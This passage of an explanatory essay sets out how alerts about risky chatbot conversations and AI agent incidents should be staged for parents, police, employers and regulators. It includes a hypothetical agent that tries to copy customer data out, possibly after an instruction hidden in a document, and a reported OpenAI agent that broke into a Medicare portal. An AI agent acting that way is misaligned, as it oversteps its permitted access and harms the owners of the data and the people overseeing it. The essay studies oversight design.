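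| After sign-in | Possible self-harm; talk with her tonight; advice and a phone number | The same reviewer, using standard wording | Who signed in, and when | Nothing new, because she has seen the wording |
| Phone call | Advice, and answers to his questions | A trained reviewer, once he calls | Each fact about Leah that the reviewer gives him | That he called, and what he learned about her |
| Short summary | "She wrote that she has started hurting herself again. She mentioned no plan." | The reviewer on the call, if it would settle a decision he faces | The text and the decision | The text |
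| Excerpt | Only the lines that someone needs to find or treat her | A second reviewer, or the first alone if there is no time | The lines, the reason, the recipient and a later check | The lines and the reason |

The lock-screen message doesn't name Leah or mention a danger, so her younger brother would learn little from it. But it is so bland that her father might mistake it for an advertisement. If he hasn't opened it within ten minutes, the company should phone him or try another adult.

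The call lets the parent and the reviewer share information. Leah's father can mention that she is writing a play, which the reviewer may not know, or that she is asleep and her door is locked. The reviewer can suggest asking whether anything has upset her lately, without mentioning the breakup. The cost of staffing the line is not prohibitive. In the example of a million accounts, the company sends 2,059 alerts. If that is a month's total and half of the parents call for 20 minutes, the calls take about 343 hours. Having one person on duty around the clock provides more than twice that, though calls would bunch in the evenings.

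If Leah's father is deciding whether to take her to hospital, a summary is worth releasing because it would help him to know whether she mentioned a plan. The summary can leave out the breakup. The condition for releasing an excerpt should be stricter. If Leah had left the house and one of her messages named a place, the people looking for her would need that line. Her father's wish to read the messages himself would not be enough, although without them he can't check the reviewer's interpretation.

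Leah should normally hear about each step as it happens. A reviewer might delay telling her if she were alone and the news could make things worse, but would have to log the reason and tell her later.

### How hospitals "break the glass"

Hospitals already have a procedure, called "breaking the glass", for opening a restricted record in a hurry. At Texas Children's, anyone who tries to open a protected record must first document a reason, but doesn't have to wait for permission. The check comes afterwards, when somebody reads the log and asks about entries that look wrong.

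*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* proposes a card that releases information in stages. Anyone who scans the card and enters a code can see basic facts. The patient must approve any request for more, but a clinician can override this requirement if the patient is unconscious.

Australia has published unusually full figures on how people use such an override. Its national system, My Health Record, holds an online summary of a person's health information, and patients can lock all or part of it with a code. A provider may override the lock to reduce a serious threat to public health, or to reduce a serious threat to somebody if getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. The override lasts five days, and working in an emergency department does not by itself justify it, according to *MHR emergency access function FAQs* from OAIC, the country's privacy regulator.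 The system automatically notifies the agency that runs it of each use, and patients can choose to get a text message or email as well.

The Australian National Audit Office found that providers used the override 80 times in July 2018 and 205 times in March 2019. The patient had restricted something in only 8.2% of the March cases, or about 17. This suggests confusion more than snooping, since a provider treating a patient with no restrictions could have seen the record anyway. The agency's follow-up was weak. It asked for a written explanation of every use, but some providers never sent one. Some replies pointed to possible breaches of the law, and the agency had reported none of these cases to the regulator.

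By 2022 the annual total had reached 6,557. OAIC surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had used the override that year, and 272 answered at least part of the survey. Of those that answered the question, 65% said nobody there had used it. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs. Over 63% of those asked why they had used the override gave no reason that matched its emergency purpose. Some, for instance, had used it with the patient's consent or to look at their own records. But only 5% gave no lawful reason, so most of the overuse they admitted to was probably legal. The survey can't show how much misuse went unnoticed, because most of these organizations didn't know they were using the override.

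Rostad and Edsberg (2006) had earlier found the same problem on a larger scale at a Norwegian hospital. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, they concluded from the hospital's logs that staff used the exceptions too often for them to count as exceptions. The logs were also too big to audit properly. Norwegian guidance on access control, *Fact sheet 14*, now tells organizations to treat each case of self-granted access as a departure from normal procedure and follow it up, which they can do only if such cases are rare.

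Following up seems to work. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a trial in which an email sent after an employee's first unauthorized look at a patient's record was 95% effective in preventing another. Employees who got no warning repeatedly looked at records without authorization. The trial was not randomized and took place at one medical center, but sending an email costs almost nothing.

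A chatbot company could require its reviewers to give a reason before they read beyond the messages around a flag, and again before they release an excerpt. If 1% of its 2,059 alerts led to an excerpt, a supervisor could check all 20 or so cases. Asking for a reason at every click would be a mistake. In *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the American Medical Association warns that prompts on every employee's record take clinicians' time away from patients, and prefers to let employees request the prompts for their own records.

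### What Leah could decide in advance

Leah could make some of these decisions before anything goes wrong. She might name her aunt as the first contact and her father as the second, and allow alerts about self-harm but not about eating. She could also write the message herself, such as "Leah is having a bad night and would like company." If she and her aunt had agreed on those words, her aunt would know what they meant, but a stranger who saw them on her aunt's phone would not.

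The company would need a rule for when the plan fails. If her aunt didn't respond within ten minutes, the alert might go to her father, and Leah should know this when she makes the plan. Her parents may also want a say in it, since she is 16. If they all discussed the plan, her father would at least already know that she had chosen someone else.

Psychiatry has tried similar plans. *Psychiatric advance directives facilitated by peer workers among people with mental illness* describes psychiatric advance directives and joint crisis plans, in which adults with mental illness state what they want to happen if a later crisis leaves them unable to decide. Directives emphasize legal force, while patients usually work out joint crisis plans with the people who treat them.

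The evidence that these documents help is mixed. *Advance decision-making in mental health*, a review written to inform law reform in England and Wales, reports that most trials tested joint crisis plans and measured whether they reduced compulsory treatment. Two of the larger trials found no overall reduction. Clinicians' involvement varied. Research on their reluctance found that some thought they already shared decisions with patients, while others doubted patients' choices would be realistic.

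A later French trial had a better result. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) compared usual care with a directive that patients could write with help from a peer worker, who had also experienced mental illness. The patients had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and came from seven hospitals in Marseille, Lyon and Paris. Over the next year, hospitals compulsorily admitted about 27% of the group offered a directive and 40% of the other group. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the document from that of the peer worker, and a form on a chatbot's settings page would provide only the document.

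Few people make such choices unless somebody helps them. In research settings, 30–50% of eligible patients complete an advance plan, and trained helpers are more effective than written information. In Australia, where people had to find the settings themselves, just over 72,000 had restricted access to their My Health Record by July 2026, or about 3 in every 1,000 records (Australian Digital Health Agency, 2026). Yet research cited in *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* found that patients say they want detailed control over who sees which parts of their records. A company should therefore offer the choices when a teenager opens an account, and write its default alert for the many who will skip them.

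The comparison with psychiatry is imperfect because a directive takes effect when the patient can no longer decide, whereas Leah can still decide at 11:40 and may have changed her mind about her aunt. If the company let her cancel every contact on the spot, the plan would fail on the nights it was made for. The company could let her swap contacts immediately but make her wait a day to remove the last one.

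### Keeping everything unreadable below a threshold

Advance plans and break-the-glass rules depend on people not looking before they should. Cryptography can make looking early impossible. Apple (2021) described a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud. Apple later abandoned the plan.

Under Apple's design, a phone would compare each photo with an encrypted list of known illegal images, without being able to tell whether the photo matched. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher". Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only once the account passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches.

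The threshold relied on secret sharing, a way of splitting a key into pieces that are useless until somebody has enough of them. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. One point on the line reveals nothing about the key, because lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the designer uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine. Each matching photo supplies one point.

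Apple's servers couldn't even count the matches below the threshold, because phones would also send fake vouchers at random. Above it, the servers could open only low-resolution copies of the matching photos. People would check these before Apple disabled the account and reported it to a child safety organization.

Apple chose a threshold of 30 matches to make false reports extremely unlikely. In a test on 100 million innocent photos, its software wrongly matched three. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and still expected to flag fewer than one account in a trillion by mistake.

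This design wouldn't suit Leah's case. Apple's system looked for copies of images on a list, but the message Leah writes tonight won't be on any list, and she may write about hurting herself only once. The chatbot company also receives her words in readable form, because the chatbot has to answer them.

The company could borrow the idea by letting reviewers open a conversation only after two separate flags. In the example of a million accounts, the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of the safe teenagers, or 4,995. Only about 25 of them would get a second false flag if the mistakes were random, but the real number would be higher because a girl writing a play about self-harm will set off the monitor every time she works on it. The rule would also miss more teenagers in danger. The monitor flags 90% of them, so under the same assumption it would flag about 810 of the 1,000 twice, 90 fewer than with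 a single flag, even if every one of them wrote a second message.

Apple's abandoned alerts to the parents of children under 13 withheld details more simply. The notification left out the photo, which stayed on the child's device, so the parent could look at it there and see whether the software had made a mistake. Leah's conversation is also in her own account. If she had been copying out a song, she could show her father the passage, and the company wouldn't need to send it. The drawback is that he could also demand to see it. Apple's *Expanded Protections* describes a later version of the feature that requires the family's passcode to be entered on the child's device before the child can view or send a sensitive image, so a child without the passcode has to ask.

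### Reporting patterns instead of people

A company can also keep back everything about individuals and report only what many of them have in common. Clio, an internal tool at the AI company Anthropic, did this for conversations with its chatbot Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explained how it worked:

1. An AI model describes each conversation briefly and leaves out private details.
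2. Software groups similar descriptions together.
3. It drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
5. A model reads the summaries and removes groups that still contain private information.

When Tamkin and colleagues checked the results from 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups.

Anthropic still uses Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let three outside research teams use it for their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that its staff read every group description before sharing it. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify a user from the results, and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source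 project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that grouped summaries can leak private details about one person, though Anthropic considers that kind of attack impractical on its live system.

A company might learn from a grouped report that 400 teenagers wrote about self-harm after a breakup last month, but it couldn't use the report to send help to Leah, because the report deliberately leaves out names. The report also covers a sample of past conversations, which may not include hers and which nobody would analyze by midnight. If her situation were unusual, the software would discard it because its group was too small. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case.

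Anthropic has to remove some of these protections to identify a particular person. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a separate version for safety work, whose results a small number of authorized staff can trace to individual accounts. In the 2024 description, that version also dropped the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. It instead protects users by limiting who may see the results, as with a restricted medical record.

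Grouped reports are better suited to improving the monitor. Clio showed that Anthropic's safety software often flagged harmless job applications and conversations about the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. In the same way, a company that alerts parents could learn that school plays keep setting off its monitor, without anyone reading the plays. It would have to treat the groups with some caution. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the originals.

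### When holding back does harm

Every step takes time, so a staged system needs a rule for skipping stages in an emergency, and the reviewer must be able to use it without anyone else's approval. If Leah had written that she had just swallowed tablets, her father shouldn't have to open a message, sign in and wait for someone to answer the phone. The reviewer should call him at once, tell him about the tablets, and fill in the log afterwards.

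Some parents will never open the details. Even doctors often leave available records unopened. *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails* cites a study of an emergency department where staff opened data from before the current visit in only 5% to 20% of cases, even when the system had told them it was there. In another study, emergency doctors tried to get a patient's longer-term records in about 10% of cases, although they believed the records would help. A father worried about his daughter has more reason to look than a doctor with a full waiting room, but he may be asleep when the alert arrives.

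The loss table for parents allows a rough estimate of the loss if some parents never sign in. The average loss is 13 for a parent who ignores the lock-screen message and does nothing, and 0.6 for one who signs in and sees an accurate urgency label. If 20 parents in 100 never signed in, the overall average would be about 3.1. At 27 in 100, it would slightly exceed 3.9, the loss when every parent acts on a bare request to check in. At that rate or higher, the company would do better to put "Please check on Leah" on the lock screen, even though her brother might read it.

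Releasing details in stages also shows Leah's father that there is more to know. A short alert with no further details available may leave him worried, but if he can request a summary, and perhaps an excerpt, he could go looking through Leah's phone for the rest. The company can make this less likely by explaining what it holds back and why, and by making the call easy.

Finally, the company has to store whatever it withholds and keep it safe. Healthcare providers reported 18 data breaches involving My Health Record in 2024–25, which affected 128 people (OAIC, 2025). That is a tiny share of more than 23 million records, but the count includes only breaches that somebody noticed and reported. A staged alert also creates new sensitive records, because a log of the father's questions reveals a good deal about both him and Leah. The company could delete the log and its copy of the flagged passage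 after a fixed period, unless Leah or her father had complained. Deletion can take time, however. When Australians cancel a My Health Record, the system blocks access immediately and deletes the clinical information within 48 hours, but copies can remain in backups for longer.

### Drafting an alert field by field

Whoever writes the template can decide what goes into each stage by testing the fields one at a time.

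1. List what the recipient could do tonight. Leah's father could wait, talk to her, or stay with her and get emergency help.
2. Start with an empty message. For each possible field, write down two realistic values.
3. Ask whether the recipient would do anything different if he read one value instead of the other. If not, leave the field out.
4. If he would, find the vaguest wording that still leads him to the right action.
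5. Put the field in the earliest stage at which he needs it.
6. Read the finished message as the subject would, and then as her brother would. Check what the sender's name, the links and the phone number give away.

For Leah's father, the test gives these results:

| Field | Two values to compare | Would he act differently? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Leah, or her sister | Yes, he would go to a different room | First name, after sign-in |
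| Type of concern | Self-harm, or threats to others | Yes, it would be a different conversation | After sign-in |
| Urgency | Tonight, or this week | Yes | After sign-in |
| Confidence | Almost certain, or a guess | Probably, in how he begins | A short phrase, after sign-in |
| Time | 11:40, or 11:10 | No | Leave out |
| Time | This evening, or last Friday | Yes | "This evening", after sign-in |
| Summary | A breakup, or a bad grade | Not in how soon he talks to her | Leave out |
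| Summary | A plan, or no plan | Yes, if he is considering a hospital | Hold for the call |
| Excerpt | Her words, or a paraphrase | No, unless they name a place or a substance | Hold, under the stated condition |
| Advice | Some, or none | Yes, he may not know how to start | After sign-in |
| Contact for questions | A number, or none | Yes, if the talk goes badly | After sign-in |

A field can pass with one pair of values and fail with another, so the drafter has to test the wording as well as the heading. The confidence field is the hardest to judge. If two drafters disagree about it, they can show both versions to a few parents and ask each what they would do next.

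## What should alerts to police, employers and regulators contain?

The field test gives different results for recipients who have never met the subject. "Please check in with Leah" might be enough for her father to check on her, but an ambulance dispatcher wouldn't know who Leah is or where to find her.

### Emergency services need a name and an address

Suppose Leah writes that she has just swallowed a bottle of acetaminophen, and her father doesn't answer his phone. The reviewer calls the emergency services and says:

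"I work for a chatbot company. Leah Marsh, who is 16, wrote at 11:40 p.m. that she had just swallowed a bottle of acetaminophen. The address on her family's account is 14 Mill Road. We can't reach her father. She hasn't mentioned a weapon. Please call me back on this number if you need anything else."

The exact time matters here because doctors treat this kind of overdose according to how long ago the person took the tablets. Her father wouldn't need it in an ordinary alert. The message also gives strangers Leah's full name and home address, but it leaves out the breakup, Sophie, and the earlier self-harm. The five disclosure levels don't rank such a message well, because they measure how much of the conversation an alert reveals and are meant for recipients who can already find the person at risk.

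The address may be the hardest field to fill in. A company may know only the user's email address and, from their internet connection, roughly which town they are in. If it has a phone number, the dispatcher may be able to locate the phone. The chatbot could also ask Leah where she is while the reviewer makes the call.

OpenAI launched its alerts to parents in September 2025 while it was still working out when to contact emergency services. It gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it couldn't reach a parent, and promised to share only the information responders needed to protect the teenager.

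Meta made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year, an average of about 52 a day. In July 2026 the company was building a way to do the same for conversations with Meta AI, for adults as well as teenagers. It refers posts that suggest a credible risk of suicide, but its stated condition for conversations is an imminent risk. Meta doesn't explain the difference. A stricter condition would make sense for something that a user wrote to a chatbot and never showed to friends.

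A referral can lead to a police visit. Meta's total doesn't show how many of the people referred were in danger, went to hospital, or came to harm during the visit, so outsiders can't tell whether the referrals did more good than harm. School alerts in Polk County led to involuntary hospitalizations, and some police checks elsewhere have ended much worse. In June 2020, a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, 26, during a wellness check. The officer said she had come towards him with a knife.

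One death doesn't show how dangerous such visits are on average, but it is a reason to tell the dispatcher anything that would help officers arrive calmly, such as that nobody suspects Leah of a crime. The reviewer should be careful not to offer guesses as reassurance, for example by saying that she is unarmed when she just hasn't mentioned a weapon.

The risk that a visit goes badly is also a reason to try a parent first when there is time. After an overdose there is no time to wait, so the reviewer should call an ambulance as soon as the father fails to answer.

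### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's monitor flagged the account in June 2025, and reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer the case, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

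Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm that is critical of OpenAI, says some of them wanted to but the company's leaders decided against it. The article also cites OpenAI's statement to the Globe and Mail that referring users to police too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

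OpenAI has since changed its criteria. Reviewers used to look for signs of an imminent and credible risk. They now recognize that a user may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means or timing with a chatbot. Experts in mental health and behavior help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI had found the shooter's second account after the police released her name.

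It isn't clear when the criteria changed. O'Leary wrote 16 days after the shooting that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on them "several months ago", and Global News asked the company for the exact date. If the looser criteria were in place before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already closed, including this one. Solomon said OpenAI would now review old cases and report any that met the new standard, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). A company that lowers its threshold should reread the cases that fell just short of the old one, since the people who wrote those messages may still be dangerous.

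OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. The Government of British Columbia (2026) is exploring legal action over what it calls "explicit, flagged threats". Its description and O'Leary's can both be true, because a threat can be explicit without a date or a plan.

Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received a warning that described no imminent plan, eight months before the attack. But they might have been able to combine it with information the company couldn't see, such as reports from a school or records of gun ownership. A vague warning can be useful to someone who already has other relevant information, such as Leah's father, who knows how she has been sleeping.

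### What the police need to know about a threat

Suppose a man named Mark tells a chatbot that the people at his old workplace will regret what they did. The police need his name, where he is, whom he has threatened, and anything he wrote about weapons or timing. If he didn't mention weapons or timing, the alert should include that too, because otherwise officers can't tell whether the reviewer checked.

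The police also have a better claim to an excerpt than a parent does, because they have to judge how serious the words are. A paraphrase such as "threatened former colleagues" could describe a plan to murder them or a plan to leave bad reviews online. The excerpt should include the messages around the threat, as the arrest of the girl in Tennessee showed. It doesn't need to include Mark's questions about his divorce or medication.

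The company can keep the rest of the conversation so that the police can ask a judge for it. Bill C-34, now before the Canadian parliament, contains a similar rule for social media. A company that takes down content that incites violence would have to preserve the content and related data for a year. It would then have to destroy whatever it would not normally have kept, unless a court order or another legal demand required it to keep the material longer. The rule would not apply to chatbots, but it would suit cases like Mark's.

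Telling the subject is harder to justify here than in Leah's case. Mark might hide a gun or act sooner if he learned that the police were coming. When social media companies notify users of certain measures taken against their content, the same bill forbids the companies to reveal that they have reported the content to the police.

### Does Canadian law require a report?

Canada's existing privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, permits disclosure in an emergency but does not require it. A company may share someone's information without consent with a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens somebody's life, health or security. The company must then inform the person whose information it shared, in writing and without delay. The American health rule on serious threats also permits disclosure without requiring it, but puts more emphasis on whether the recipient can prevent the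 harm.

British Columbia Premier David Eby called in February for a national threshold for reports by AI companies. In September, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the criminal code to hold AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later, in response to news stories suggesting that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would take up AI safety that fall (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026).

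Bill C-34 would not create the threshold Eby wants. Under the text from the Parliament of Canada, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. The company would not have to tell the police, though the government could add further measures for such cases by regulation.

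The bill would, however, make companies tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying the police. They would also have to report how often they notified the police, which agencies they contacted, and the circumstances. The reports would have to exclude personal information, and the version companies publish would also have to leave out the circumstances of each notification.

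The law professor Geist (2026) favored a similar approach in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, arguing for openness about companies' decisions instead of mandatory reports to the police. Critics think even the milder approach goes too far. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, predicts that companies will take the disclosure rule as encouragement to hand over private conversations, which the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to read.

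The objection is plausible, because a company that must publish its total may worry that a low one will make it look careless. But it applies much more strongly to transcripts than to short alerts. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an analysis of the bill's effect on constitutional rights, explains that a law authorizing a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. A future law that made chatbot companies send entire conversations to the police would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

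None of this is law yet. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* reported on December 5, 2026, that a parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses and would consider amendments in the new year.

### Alerts about AI agents at work

Employers also need prompt alerts when an AI agent they use does something it shouldn't, because agents can open files, run programs and send messages with little supervision.

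Suppose Daniel works for an insurance company and uses an agent to sort claims. At 2:14 on a Thursday afternoon, the agent tries to copy a file of customers' details to a storage site outside the company, and the network blocks it. That morning Daniel had also asked the agent to help him write to his doctor. The person who oversees the company's agents could receive this alert:

"At 2:14 p.m. today, an AI agent in the claims department tried to copy a customer file to an outside storage site. The file has about 2,000 records, including health information. The network blocked the transfer, and we have paused the agent. We don't yet know what prompted the attempt. The agent's commands are in session 4471."

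Each detail affects what the overseer does next. If nobody had stopped the agent, she would first cut off its access. She uses the time to work out which logs to check, and she decides whom to call based on which system was affected. She needs to know what kind of data the file holds because the company may have to notify customers if any of it got out.

This alert affects the privacy of Daniel and the customers. Describing the agent's commands exactly harms nobody's privacy unless the commands contain someone's data, so the company can report the technical details in full while limiting what it discloses about people. The alert can leave out the customers' diagnoses, because the overseer can tell that the file was sensitive without them. It can also leave out Daniel's letter to his doctor, which has nothing to do with the transfer.

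It is harder to decide whether the alert should name Daniel. His name in an alert about a data leak would make him look guilty, although he may only have asked the agent to tidy a folder, or the agent may have followed an instruction hidden in a document from a customer. But he could be the person able to explain what happened fastest. If the alert gives a session number instead, the overseer can pause the agent at once and look up Daniel's name if she needs to talk to him. If his instruction led to the transfer, she should see that instruction, but still not the letter.

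Some workplace software already hides details by default. Microsoft's Purview, which looks for signs that employees are leaking data or breaking company rules, replaces their names with pseudonyms and limits which staff can see more. By contrast, the 2025 documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes a log that employers can collect and that is linked to the user's account. The log shows which tools the agent used, when it used them, and whether each attempt succeeded, but it gives only the length of the user's prompts unless the employer turns on the full text.

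An employer can build alerts from Claude Code's log, and those alerts can't leak text that the log never contained. But an investigator may later want a prompt that nobody kept. A company could store prompts separately for a few weeks and require overseers to give a reason before opening one, as hospitals do with restricted records.

An alert also doesn't need to go to Daniel's manager. The overseer can pause an agent and secure a file, while the manager might be more interested in how Daniel spends his time. If an employer uses safety alerts to check on productivity, employees will have good reason to move their work to tools the company can't see.

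### What regulators must learn, and how soon

A regulator has even less need to know who Daniel is. It needs to know about the system and the harm so that it can decide whether to investigate, warn other companies or order a product off the market.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, both require incident reporting. The table compares SB 53 with Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine.

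| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider of a high-risk AI system | The developer of a frontier model |
| Recipient | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
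| Usual deadline | 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident | 15 days after the developer discovers it |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread violation | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Required fields | None listed in the article itself | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model |
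| Later corrections | The provider may send an incomplete report first | The developer may amend its report |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law |

California's four fields are close to a level 4 alert, since they call for a short summary and no transcript. None requires a user's name. They also omit what the developer has done to stop the problem, which a regulator would probably ask about first.

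The EU's voluntary Code of Practice (2025) gives a fuller list for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to report the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, their response, and an analysis of the cause. A first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days. Companies then send updates until they have resolved the incident, and a final report afterwards.

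In both places, confidentiality keeps other companies from learning from the reports. But if a company had to publish every report immediately, it would write as little as it could, and a description of a security hole might help criminals use it. From 2027, California is due to publish an anonymized summary of incidents every year. Because there are only a few frontier developers, though, it may still be obvious which company had the problem.

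### Three months before anyone in Canberra knew

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | What happened | Days since the previous event |
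|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 1 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a security hole | 4 |
| September 19 | Nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office | 4 |

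OpenAI's email explained that a model had found a way to make the server run its instructions, and listed what the model had done there, including reading parts of internal files and creating a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, and it offered a briefing. Services Australia could start work on a repair with these details, and sharing them did not harm any patient's privacy.

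The notice was late, however, and OpenAI sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency's security chief then told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", although an agent had already used it. A phone call to the agency's 24-hour security center might have saved most of those 36 hours.

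OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and has acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Waiting for a complete account is an understandable mistake, because a company that reports too early may have to correct itself. But in August OpenAI could have written two sentences naming the portal and explaining that its software had got in. Services Australia was still fixing the portal in mid-September, so someone with worse intentions could have found the same way in.

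The direct damage seems to have been small. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the agent had reached patients' records, or changed data that hospitals relied on, three months of silence could have hurt people.

A 15-day deadline counted from August 12 would have required OpenAI to send a notice by August 27, two weeks before it did. A five-day deadline would have required one by August 17. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, because both deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. Only better monitoring of its own agents could have shortened that period.

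SB 53 might not have required a report, because nobody died or was injured and the harm was far below the scale that the law calls catastrophic. Even if California had received a report, its Office of Emergency Services could not have repaired a server in Australia. The organization whose system an agent has entered therefore needs its own alert, with technical details that a regulator may not need.

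Australia plans to write its own rules. A government review recommended considering "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Ministers want a regulator that can penalize companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, and legislation is expected in 2027. The legislation will need to define "rapidly" in hours or days. The government should also name a reporting address that is monitored overnight, because a company can meet its deadline and still send the report to an inbox that nobody opens until the following afternoon.

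### The minimum for each recipient

One event can require several alerts. If Daniel's agent had broken into a hospital's network and disabled equipment, his employer, the hospital, a regulator and perhaps the police would all need to know. A single message to all of them would either omit technical details that the hospital needs or send those details to people who have no use for them. The deadlines below are suggestions, and most are stricter than current law.

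| Recipient | What the alert must contain | What to leave out or mask | When to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatcher | Full name, address or best known location, what has happened and when, a number to call back | The reasons for the person's distress, earlier conversations, other people's names | Immediately |
| Police, about a threat to others | Name, location, the threat with the messages around it, any target, weapon or date, the reviewer's confidence | The rest of the conversation, which the company preserves in case a court orders its release | Immediately if the danger is imminent, otherwise the same day |
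| Employer's overseer | What the agent did, when, the system and type of data affected, whether anyone has stopped it | Customers' details, unrelated prompts, and at first the employee's name | Within minutes if the agent is still running |
| Organization whose system an agent entered | The system, the date, how the agent got in, what it read or changed, whether it still has access, a technical contact | Personal data that the agent retrieved, unless the organization needs it to find the people affected | Within a day of discovery, before the investigation is complete |
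| Regulator | The date, the model, what happened, the harm, what the company has done about it | Names of users and employees, conversations | A first report within days and a full one later |
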